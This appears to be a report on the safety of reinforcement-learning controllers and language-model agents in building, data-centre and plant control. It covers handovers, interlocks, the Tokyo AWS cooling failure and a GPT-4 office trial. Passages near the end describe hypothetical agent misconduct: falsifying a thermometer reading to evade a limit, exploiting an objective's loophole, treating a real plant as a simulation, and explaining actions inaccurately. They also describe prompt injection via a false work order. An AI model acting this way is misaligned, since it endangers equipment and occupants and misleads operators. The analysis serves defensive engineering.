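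Human override is also less reliable than its place at the top of the system suggests. HSE expects operators in a well-designed system to fail to take the right action about one in every ten times it is needed. It accepts a failure rate of one in 100 at best, where the owner has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Google has not published how often operators overrode the controller or how often any of the other mechanisms acted, so nobody outside the company can tell which was used most.

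### How the Trane trials returned to fixed rules

The trials with Trane had a simpler arrangement, which Luo and colleagues describe in more detail. The rule-based controller ran each plant by default. The RL controller could send commands, but they took effect only after an operator turned on a switch at the building management system.

The plant returned to rule-based control automatically if a constraint was violated by more than a tolerable amount, or if the RL controller failed to produce any command because of a software bug or contradictory limits. Google and Trane could each also turn the RL controller off if they disliked what it was doing.

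After someone had turned the RL controller off by hand, it could not resume until Trane turned the switch back on, just as a latching safety trip stays tripped until it is reset. If the controller had resumed as soon as the readings looked normal, it could have repeated the same mistake every few minutes, with the rules correcting the effects in between.

These exits also revealed faults. Automatic checks caught many problems with the live data, but the team found some only by watching the controller closely or investigating why the plant had rejected it. When a sensor reading was briefly missing, the software filled the gap with an earlier value. This avoided needless exits but meant that the controller acted on an old measurement for a while.

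The BMS had its own safety checks and could change a command before passing it on. This protects the equipment but can mislead a controller that learns from recorded commands. Suppose the controller commands water at 4 °C and the BMS changes the command to 6 °C. If the records contain only the original command, the next model will learn that 4 °C water takes as little energy to produce as 6 °C water, which would make the controller more likely to command 4 °C again. Recording the command that the equipment received avoids the problem.

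### Checking a learned policy in advance

Software can filter a learning controller's commands one at a time, as the BMS did, or engineers can check the whole policy before it runs. A filter has to allow for the time equipment needs to respond. If a chiller's water is cooling by 0.5 °C a minute and the compressor takes three minutes to slow down, the filter must act while the water is still at least 1.5 °C above its lower limit. A filter that intervenes only when the next command would itself break the limit will act too late.

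Checking a whole policy is difficult when the policy is a neural network or a random search. An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, ran an existing RL controller ten times on the same simulated day. The controller searched at random for good plans, so its choices varied. In the same situation, it had a more than 10 percent chance each of choosing a heating setpoint of 15 °C and one of 22 °C. These setpoints use different amounts of energy, so they cannot both be the best choice.

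The researchers replaced this controller with a decision tree, a branching series of comparisons that ends in a setpoint. The tree might first test whether the room is below 20 °C, then whether anyone is in it. To build it, they ran the original controller many times for each situation and kept its most frequent output. This took about half a second per situation, and covering even a coarse grid of all possible inputs would have taken 444 hours, so they used situations close to those in the historical weather and building data. As a result, the tree has fewer examples from rare weather, which is also when an unusual action is most likely.

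Two of their checks cover every branch of the tree. The setpoint must be below the room's temperature when the room is too warm, and above it when the room is too cold. The method finds and corrects the branches that break these rules. A third check estimates how likely a comfortable room is to stay comfortable, and compares that probability with a minimum the building manager chooses.

In simulation, the tree's energy savings were 68.4 percent larger than the original controller's. If the original had saved 10 percent of a building's energy, the tree would have saved about 17 percent. The tree also improved comfort more, by 14.8 percent, and needed about a thousandth of the computation. Making the policy easier to check did not make it worse in this case, probably because taking the most frequent choice removed much of the randomness.

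However, the two exact checks guarantee only that the controller heats a cold room and cools a hot one, not that it does so by a sensible amount. If a room at 19 °C is too cold, setpoints of 20 and 23 °C both pass. The checks also rely on the thermometer's reading, even if it is wrong. The tree has six inputs and chooses two setpoints. It would be much harder to define correct answers in advance for the Trane trials, which had 50 inputs and twelve commands.

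### Combinations that no limit covers

Most interlocks monitor one measurement or one machine, so they can miss a harmful combination of settings that are each acceptable alone. Suppose a building's supply and extract fans may each move between 4 and 10 cubic metres of air per second. In winter, an optimiser cuts the supply to 4 to reduce heating, while the extract stays at 8 because another system controls it. Both fans are within their limits, but the remaining 4 cubic metres per second now enters through doors and gaps, unheated and unfiltered. If the building has a gas boiler that takes its air from the room, the suction can pull exhaust gas back down the flue.

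A limit on the difference between the two flows would prevent this, but someone has to foresee the problem to add one. A team of engineers could review all 66 pairs of the twelve commands in a day or two. But the commands also form 220 groups of three, and the Trane controller could choose among millions of complete combinations.

Limits on combinations can also be hard to write correctly. Luo and colleagues had to satisfy one constraint in which the maximum for a single temperature depended on six other quantities, some of them sensor readings and others values that the facility manager had chosen and might change. An engineer reading such a formula cannot easily tell whether it would still be right on an unusual day.

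### Damage that builds up slowly

An interlock responds to the present condition and usually doesn't record how often that condition has come close to the limit. The Trane plant's rule against starting and stopping a chiller more than once in two hours still permits 12 starts a day. If a compressor's motor lasts for 20,000 starts, the controller could wear it out in less than five years without breaking this rule. At two starts a day, the motor would last 27 years.

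If each extra motor start saves a little electricity, the controller's reported results improve every month until the motor fails. Adding a cost per start to the controller's objective would help. If a replacement motor costs $40,000, each start uses up $2 of the motor's life, and with that cost in its objective, the controller will start the motor only when doing so saves more than $2.

Luo and colleagues avoided one such problem in the Trane trials by not letting the controller choose the order in which the chillers started and stopped. They left that decision to somebody else because the plant had to share running time fairly among its chillers over several weeks, far longer than the controller's predictions reached.

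### The handover

Returning to fixed rules can cause trouble because the optimiser may leave the plant in a state that the rules never produce. Suppose the imaginary server room from the TELUS example warms by one degree every six minutes without cooling, and the fallback controller waits 15 minutes before starting another cooling unit. The room warms by 2.5 degrees in that time. This is harmless if the old controller had kept the room four degrees below its limit, but if an optimiser had kept it only one degree below, the servers overheat even though the fallback controller follows its rules correctly.

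A handover may also change many settings at once. An optimiser might be running three tower fans slowly when the fallback rules specify two at full speed, colder water and a different number of pumps. Changing everything immediately can trip a flow switch, which stops a chiller when its cooling is needed. Changing the settings gradually avoids this but keeps the old ones in place for longer, and they may have caused the handover.

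The rules can also become outdated while the optimiser is running the plant. If staff replace a pump and update only the optimiser's model, they may not notice the omission until the optimiser fails. In the Trane trials, the two controllers alternated daily, so the team tested the handover dozens of times. Most of those handovers were scheduled and happened while the plant was working normally, which is easier than taking over during a fault. An owner who runs an optimiser all year won't test the handover regularly unless someone schedules it.

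### Tokyo, August 2019

Several of these weaknesses combined in a failure at a Tokyo data centre run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. At 12:36 p.m. on 23 August 2019, servers in part of the site began to shut down because they were too hot. Staff restored the cooling at 3:21 p.m., and most of the affected servers were working again by 6:30 p.m. Some never recovered from the heat and loss of power. The failure temporarily stopped online games and smartphone payment apps (Japan Times, 2021).

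AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon EBS Service Event* (2019) traces the event to the system that controls and optimises the site's cooling. This system ran on several computers so that one could take over from another. Just before the failure, it was moving its work from one computer to another, which requires the new computer to collect the latest information from the chillers, fans and temperature sensors. A bug in third-party software made this exchange grow until the control system stopped responding.

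If the control system went down, the cooling equipment was supposed to switch automatically to maximum cooling until it came back. Most of the data centre's cooling equipment did so, but a small part shut down instead. Operators then tried to bypass the control system with a "purge" mode that quickly blows out hot air, but this also failed. With the control system down, they could see very little of what the cooling equipment was doing, so they had to inspect and reset the machines by hand.

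Some of the programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that operate the air-handling units, had also stopped responding. Maximum cooling and purge mode both depended on them. Suppose each of these two protections fails once in 100 attempts for reasons of its own. If the failures were independent, both protections would fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if the shared controllers stop responding once in 200 attempts, both fail together about once in 200, even if the rest of the equipment is more reliable.

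The true odds in Tokyo may have been worse than that, because AWS believed that the bug and its effects had disabled both the control system and the small computers. If so, the same event made protection necessary and disabled it, as happens when a controller and a cut-out share a thermometer that gets stuck.

Afterwards, the company turned off the type of handover that had triggered the bug and trained its staff to recognise the problem and reset the equipment faster. It also began changing the air-handling units so that purge mode would bypass the small computers, as it already did in the newest data centres. Only the bypass removes the shared component. Training helps staff with a fault they have seen before, but they may not recognise a different one if they cannot see the state of the plant.

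The fault lay in an exchange of messages, not in the choice of a setpoint, and the summary does not describe the control system as one that learns. But any optimiser would depend on the same sensors, network and small computers. Although a better learning algorithm would not have kept the servers cool, they might have stayed cool if the operators had been able to start a fan without any of that software.

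Outsiders know these details because many customers lost service. AWS promises a public summary only for failures with a broad and significant effect on customers, and its list contains 18 such failures since 2011. A controller that wore out a chiller early or overheated a few racks would not meet that standard. Even large failures can remain unexplained for a time. In May 2026, servers overheated at an AWS site in the eastern United States, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had to halt trading. The Stack (2026) reported AWS's efforts to add cooling capacity but gave no cause for the overheating.

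### Colorado, summer 2022

In the other incident, the equipment did what the company running it wanted. On a hot Tuesday in 2022, about 22,000 customers of the electricity company Xcel Energy in Colorado could not change their thermostats, which showed an "energy emergency". According to the television station Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, one customer said the thermostat was locked at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C), and others reported on social media that their homes had reached as much as 88 °F (31 °C).

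The customers had joined a programme that let Xcel adjust their thermostats on hot days, in return for a $100 credit and $25 a year. Xcel said that day was the first time in the programme's six years that it had blocked customers from overriding the adjustment, and that it did so because of an unexpected outage in Pueblo, hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. It pointed out that the programme was voluntary and that customers had agreed to give up some control.

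No learning controller was involved, and Xcel presented the lock as deliberate, so the action was unexpected only to the occupants. If the lock reduced each home's demand by 1 kW, it freed 22 MW for the rest of the grid. Boston 25 News reports that Xcel has 1.3 million electricity customers in Colorado, so the lock caused discomfort for fewer than 2 percent of them. A company could reasonably accept this discomfort to avoid a blackout, though the customer who spoke to Denver7 did not know that the programme allowed the lock.

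The incident is relevant to optimisers because owners often offer a manual override as the final safeguard. The override had worked on ordinary hot days for six years, and customers reasonably expected that it always would. But the heat that made them want more cooling also helped to cause the shortage that led Xcel to block the override. Its record on ordinary hot days was therefore poor evidence that it would work when customers needed it most.

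The lock also lacked a simple limit on room temperature. A room can get much hotter than the thermostat setting if the house is poorly insulated or the air conditioner is weak. If the customers' readings were right, some homes were 5 °C warmer than the locked setting that Denver7 reported. Unlocking the thermostat in any home above 29 °C, for example, would have returned control to the people in the hottest homes while the other homes continued to save electricity.

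## Language-model agents in physical control

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to generate text. A language-model agent uses such a model to plan and to act through software tools, including some that control equipment. An owner can give the agent a goal in ordinary language without first building a simulator or collecting months of records. This makes agents much easier to install than MPC or RL, but owners can also easily install one without writing down what it must not do.

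Research on language-model agents controlling real equipment has barely begun. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 peer-reviewed studies published up to March 2026. Only four were pilots, and none reported sustained operation. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 used only simulation. Peer-reviewed work lags behind engineering practice, as the reviewers point out, so companies may already be running agents that no study describes.

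### GPT-4 in a Yokohama office

The review found only one real building in which a language model chose the setpoints. *Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 in a 322-square-metre office in Yokohama, Japan, during the winter of 2024. Seven heating and cooling units served the room, where about 19 people worked on an average day.

Every two hours, software sent GPT-4 a prompt listing the temperature near each unit, the weather, earlier settings and their results, an estimate of each unit's electricity use, and the workers' ratings of how warm or cold they felt. GPT-4 returned a setpoint for each unit, or an instruction to switch it off. The software ran the prompt ten times and kept the most common answer. People then checked the settings and entered them by hand.

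In one version of the test, GPT-4 also received a description of a map showing where people were sitting and which areas were warm. The researchers compared both versions with the office's usual winter setting of 23 °C. The discomfort score measures how far the workers' ratings were typically from "comfortable", on a scale where 3 is the worst.

| Control | Electricity (kWh per day) | Discomfort score |
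|---|---|---|
| Constant 23 °C | 82.4 | 1.18 |
| GPT-4 | 42.9 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 with the map | 53.6 | 0.87 |

GPT-4 used 48 percent less electricity without the map and 35 percent less with it. After correcting for outdoor temperature and the number of people, Sawada and colleagues still found a saving of 49.5 kWh a day without the map (95 percent confidence interval 41 to 58). This is more than the difference in the table, which suggests that GPT-4 happened to run the office on colder days.

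However, the baseline was easy to beat. Each unit was set to 23 °C all day and switched between heating and cooling independently, so one unit could have been heating while its neighbour cooled. On the day the researchers show in detail, GPT-4 chose setpoints of 20 to 22 °C in the morning and switched several units off in the afternoon. A timer and a lower setpoint might have saved much of the same electricity, just as fixed minimum setpoints cost less than Li and Zhang's RL controller in their simulated building.

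Without the map, GPT-4 sometimes switched units off while people were sitting nearby, because nobody there had sent a rating. The discomfort score includes only areas with ratings, so it would miss a person who was cold but didn't send one. *ThermoLLM* (2026), which describes another language-model controller, cites the trial as a sign that redundant information can make decisions worse. But the map showed GPT-4 which areas were occupied, so part of the extra electricity used with the map may have heated people whom the version without it had overlooked.

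The electricity estimate in the prompt also had a gap that an optimiser could have exploited. It counted 3 kW for a unit whose setpoint was at least 1.5 °C above the room temperature, and nothing otherwise. A controller could therefore have kept warming the office in small steps, with each setpoint 1.4 °C above the room temperature, without adding to the estimate. The estimate's correlation with measured consumption was only 0.21. GPT-4 does not seem to have exploited the gap, but people were checking its settings and one short trial is weak evidence.

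Asking the model ten times protects against random errors but not against errors that all the answers share. If each answer had an independent 10 percent chance of being bad, five or more of the ten would be bad only about once in 600 rounds. But if a thermometer reads 2 °C low, all ten answers rely on the same wrong temperature.

Sawada and colleagues later gave the trial's records to newer models. They estimated that OpenAI's o1 would have used 5 percent less electricity than GPT-4, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have used 15 percent more because it would have kept more units on. Changing the language model therefore changes the controller. Neubauer and colleagues warn that providers update their models silently, so an owner who rents one over the internet could get a different controller without changing anything in the building.

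### Tests with household records and simulators

*Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents* (He and Jazizadeh, 2025) reports a test of a home-energy agent on 120 requests, using data from four households. The agent was right on 97 percent of requests that relied on its memory, 86 percent of requests to control devices, 77 percent of energy analyses, 74 percent of scheduling tasks and 49 percent of cost estimates.

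A household that gave such an agent ten device commands a day would see about ten mistakes a week, most of them probably as harmless as switching on the wrong lamp. Errors in the agent's cost estimates are more worrying if its goal is to lower the bill. Like a wrong model in MPC, a wrong estimate could lead the agent to choose an expensive schedule and report a saving.

In *Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control*, Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues gave language models a much narrower role. In a simulated house, four RL controllers each proposed a heat-pump setting every five minutes, and the language model either picked one or blended two. If its second attempt at an answer was also unusable, one of the RL controllers took over.

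Over ten simulated days, GPT-4.1 earned 5.1 percent more reward than the best RL controller alone. Two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, earned 2 to 8 percent less than that controller. The prompt listed the immediate reward each proposed setting would earn, so a simple rule could have picked the setting with the highest reward. Following such a rule might explain some of GPT-4.1's gain, but Demirel and colleagues did not test it. The small models had the same information but did worse, so GPT-4.1 was at least better at using it.

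The language-model answers took one to three seconds, compared with 14 milliseconds for a reinforcement-learning controller. One to three seconds is fast enough for a supervisory controller that acts every five minutes, but too slow for many local loops.

In *LC-Opt*, Naug, Guillen-Perez and colleagues (2025) built a public benchmark from a simulation of the liquid cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Some of their RL controllers ran the cooling towers to save energy, while others adjusted the coolant to keep groups of servers within a temperature range. The best version met the temperature requirement 95.6 percent of the time and cut cooling-tower energy by 13 percent. An RL controller that couldn't control individual valves met the requirement only 64.9 percent of the time.

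The team then trained language models to imitate an RL controller's decisions and explain them. The language models did better than the controller, probably because imitation smoothed out its erratic choices. An and colleagues got a similar result when they replaced a random search with a decision tree. But if the RL controller had found a loophole in its reward, the language models would probably have learned to use it too, and to explain those decisions fluently.

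### The argument from optimisers to agents

The cases from buildings, greenhouses and industrial plants suggest a reason to treat agents more cautiously than ordinary optimisers. Optimisers exploit whatever their objectives and limits leave out. Unlike a controller that only sends setpoints, an agent can also write code, change configurations and use other systems, so a fixed list of permitted actions protects a plant less well against it.

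The claim about optimisers has strong support in simulation, where controllers left a house unheated when the penalty for discomfort was low and used free cooling that was physically impossible. There is less evidence from working plants. Most of the surprising actions that people could explain there either saved energy or resulted from an incorrect model or sensor reading.

Whether the claim applies to language models depends on how the agent works. In Yokohama, GPT-4 gave plausible answers to a description of the office rather than searching thousands of combinations for the lowest score, which may be why it missed the gap in the electricity estimate. But an agent that writes and runs its own optimisation program does search, so any gap in that program's objective matters as much as it would in MPC.

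An agent's wider range of actions makes some limits easy to get around. The controller in the Trane trials had twelve commands, none of which could correct a thermometer. An agent with an engineer's login to the BMS might be able to do that, since it is ordinary maintenance. Suppose the supply water must not exceed 45 °F, and the agent lowers the supply thermometer's reading by 2 °F because the chiller's thermometer disagrees with it. The plant can now send out water at 47 °F while the screen shows 45 °F. The observation constraint no longer keeps the water at or below 45 °F, because the agent can change the observation. In the real 47 °F case, at least the controller could not alter the thermometers.

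A language-model agent can direct people as well as equipment. Before the Yokohama trial, the researchers asked GPT-4 to regulate four imaginary rooms and give workers instructions for their comfort. It advised a worker in the coldest room to move to another one. This can use less energy than heating the room, and the worker might welcome the advice, but might object to having to change desks every two hours. An objective based only on temperature and electricity use would not account for that inconvenience.

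Language-model agents can also introduce errors when they write code. Neubauer and colleagues describe a system of four agents that cut the time needed to write a building simulation from four hours to nine minutes. Every simulation ran, but the researchers warn that a generated model can run without errors and still contain the wrong walls, schedules or equipment connections. An agent that used such a model to choose setpoints could exploit these mistakes.

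A list of permitted actions also becomes harder to review as it grows, because actions that are safe alone can cause harm together. In the thermometer example, each operation could be on the list for a good reason, and the harm would come from combining them. The twelve commands in the Trane trials form 66 pairs, but 200 commands would form 19,900, so checking every pair would take about 300 times as long.

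However, if an agent's only connection to the plant is a gateway that accepts the same twelve numbers, the old limits protect the plant as well as they did against the RL controller. Interlocks should also hold against an agent, as long as they are independent of every system it can change.

### Can agents understand, explain and ask?

Supporters of agents can reply that a language model has common-sense knowledge of what owners want. It would be unlikely to recommend shutting down an entire data centre to save energy, as Google's early algorithms reportedly did, because its training text describes what data centres are for. GPT-4 also ran the Yokohama office without training on that building.

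GPT-4 acted less sensibly in the preliminary test. With a cooling target of 22 °C, it gave more cooling to a room at 19 °C than to one at 23 °C. Only about 30 percent of its answers put the rooms in a consistent order. The model dates from 2023 and current ones are far more capable, so this mistake is weak evidence about today's agents.

A better model would still lack knowledge that exists only at the site. An agent can't learn from general reading whether the four-degree margin in the TELUS server room was there because of the weather or to give staff time to react, or whether a particular greenhouse sells tomatoes or whole plants. Common sense helps most where nearly all owners want the same thing. For example, a current language model would very likely mention carbon dioxide if asked what an energy objective for ventilation leaves out, so engineers could use one to review an objective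 before running an optimiser.

Another possible advantage of language-model agents is that they can explain their actions. Operators at the Yokkaichi chemical plant phoned a colleague because they did not understand what the RL controller was doing with the valves. An agent could have answered them directly, though its answer would have helped only if it was true.

In the preliminary test, GPT-4 generated advice for the worker to move closer to the target temperature of 22 °C, then recommended a room at 25 °C, although another was at 23 °C. Its output also described the worker as feeling cold, when the worker had only rated the room 5 out of 10 for comfort.

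Newer models gave more elaborate explanations. For the last decision on 7 March, GPT-4o, o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 all recommended the same settings, with three units at 20 °C and four off. GPT-4o explained that saving energy mattered more than comfort, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Gemini 2.0 gave comfort a weight of 0.7 and energy 0.3, and said that it was maximising

$$0.7\sum_i\frac{1}{|R_i-23|+|F_i|}-0.3\sum_i|T_i-R_i|.$$

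Here $R_i$ is the room temperature near unit $i$, $F_i$ is the worker's rating, with zero meaning comfortable, and $T_i$ is the setpoint. The settings do not follow from the formula, because the setpoint appears only in the energy part, which is smallest when the setpoint equals the room temperature. Two hours earlier, the areas around the three running units were at 23 to 26 °C, so the formula would have favoured setpoints in about that range, not 20 °C. The comfort part also divides by zero when a room is at exactly 23 °C and the worker is comfortable.

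The settings may still have been good, but an operator who relied on the explanation would have misunderstood how the controller behaves. For LC-Opt, experts checked whether the explanations matched the actions and covered every part of them. This check can catch contradictions, but it does not show that the stated reason produced the action.

Records are more reliable when an engineer can verify them. At the Burnaby refinery, researchers explained two surprising actions by the controller by identifying which limits were active. A language-model agent could speed up that search through more than 100 variables, and the engineer could then check its answer against the controller's records.

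Unlike an ordinary optimiser, an agent can also ask a person before it acts. A controller that acts every five minutes makes roughly 105,000 decisions a year, too many for a person to approve. If the agent asked about only the most unusual 1 percent, it would send a manageable three or so questions a day. But it would first have to recognise the unusual cases, and a thermometer that had slowly drifted by 2 °C would probably not look unusual. People also often don't answer, as the Yokohama trial illustrates, so an agent needs a safer default than switching off the heating when nobody replies.

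### Do buildings need the extra caution?

Buildings may tolerate an agent's mistakes. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (Zech, Hammes and colleagues, 2026) draws on two Austrian projects to argue that safety-critical failures are rare. Walls and furniture store heat, so temperatures change slowly. Interlocks block dangerous states, and building codes require other protections. According to the paper, the European Union's AI Act classifies building AI as low-risk for this reason.

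This argument works well for an ordinary office. If a controller sends a bad setpoint at 2 p.m., somebody will probably complain before anything breaks. The argument is weaker for a server room that warms by a degree every six minutes. In Tokyo, cooling equipment and its backup failed together, and some servers never recovered. The argument is also weaker for a greenhouse, where one cold night can damage a crop that took three months to grow.

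Zech and colleagues base their view on project experience rather than a count of failures. They mainly discuss reinforcement learning and model predictive controllers for heating, cooling and lighting. The record of such controllers is not direct evidence about agents that can also change alarm limits or control programs. The researchers also do not conclude that mistakes are unimportant. Mistakes can waste energy and wear equipment, which cannot be undone, and operators switch off controllers they no longer trust.

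Another approach is to limit the agent to proposing setpoints. In Yokohama, GPT-4 had no means of changing a thermostat itself. In Demirel and colleagues' simulated house, a language model could only pick one of the settings proposed by the RL controllers or blend two of them. Even a bad choice therefore stayed within the range of those proposals, but switching between controllers every five minutes could still produce a pattern that no single controller would produce.

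Restricting an agent's access removes the risks that come from wider access, but not those that agents share with other optimisers. Google's, TELUS's and Trane's controllers could change little more than setpoints and switches, yet their actions still surprised people. A person who reviews an agent's proposals can catch an absurd one, but would probably approve a reasonable-looking temperature based on a faulty sensor reading.

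Limiting an agent to setpoint changes also rules out some of the most useful things it could do. In the Berkeley office, the MPC controller commanded broken compressors to run at full speed until researchers noticed and changed the limits in its model. An agent that read the maintenance log might have found the failure sooner, but correcting the model requires a configuration change. As a reasonable compromise, the agent could propose such changes for an engineer to approve. Compressors fail far less often than setpoints change, so the engineer would have time to check each proposal.

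Neubauer and colleagues favour similarly limited roles, such as tidying sensor and equipment names, finding information in manuals, drafting simulations for engineers to review and advising operators of MPC systems. Even tidying names needs checking. The Koala greenhouse team mixed up two screens, so a command for one moved the other. An agent that labelled thousands of devices with 99 percent accuracy would mislabel dozens, and each error could cause a similar mix-up.

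### When an agent works on a simulated and a live plant

Testing an agent in simulation first is sensible, but if the agent also has access to the real plant, it may treat the plant as part of the simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that AI models told they were in a simulation had acted on real systems and tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real.

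A building agent could easily face the same ambiguity. Zech and colleagues recommend testing controllers in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the building kept up to date with live sensor data. An RL controller can explore there without wasting energy or making anyone uncomfortable. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a related design for keeping a production line running after faults. A language model supervises the existing controllers, and digital twins help evaluate the actions it proposes.

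In such a system, the agent may send commands with the same names and format to both the copy and the plant. The better the copy is, the harder it is to tell from the readings which one the agent is controlling. Changing a setpoint and watching the temperature wouldn't distinguish them, because a good copy would respond much as the real plant does.

Suppose the agent is testing how far it can slow the water through a chiller. In simulation, it can keep reducing the flow until the water freezes, and so find the limit without damaging anything. If it mistakes the real chiller for the simulation and runs the same test, only the flow switch and the freeze cut-out protect the tubes. Mistaking the simulation for the real plant is less dramatic but could also do harm. An agent might correct a fault in the simulation and report success when the simulated rooms cool down, while the real rooms stay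 hot.

The risk may be greatest when the agent moves from testing to real operation. Naug and colleagues propose moving controllers from the benchmark to a "shadow mode" and then to production. In shadow mode, a controller normally receives live data, but its commands do not reach the equipment. An agent could have weeks of records in which extreme commands had no consequences. On the first day of real operation, the readings would look the same, but the commands would take effect. Zech and colleagues reject shadow mode for heating and cooling. One problem is that the building never responds to the controller's commands, so the test can't show what they would have done.

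Engineers need to tell the agent whether it is controlling a simulation or the real plant, but this is not enough, because the label may be wrong or the agent may discount it. They can also put the two systems on separate networks with separate passwords, so that a test session cannot reach real equipment. The plant's gateway should enforce its limits whatever the agent has been told.

### Guidance for operators

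The most relevant official guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which explicitly covers language models and AI agents. CISA, the US agency responsible for infrastructure cybersecurity, wrote it with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, including building management systems.

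CISA's guidance asks owners to understand the risks of AI, decide whether they have a good reason to use it in a particular plant, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and failsafe mechanisms. Several of the risks it lists also apply to ordinary optimisers, such as poor sensor data, models that become less accurate as the plant changes, and decisions that nobody can explain. CISA also warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand, which would make a fallback to manual control less safe.

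Language models bring two further complications. First, their developers usually build in some randomness, so an agent may pass a test once and fail the same test the next time. Engineers therefore need to repeat each test many times. Second, an attacker can put instructions in text that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. For example, an attacker could use a false work order to tell an agent to raise an alarm limit "for maintenance". An RL controller that reads only numbers can receive false sensor data, but it can't follow a written instruction. Neubauer and colleagues found that few of the designs they reviewed checked the source of the text their agents read.

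CISA also divides an organisation's systems into levels, from sensors and valves at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. It says companies typically use predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly with data exported from the plant. CISA does not present this as a requirement, but an agent that sent setpoints straight to a BMS would be working at level 2 or 3, much closer to the equipment than is usual for a language model.
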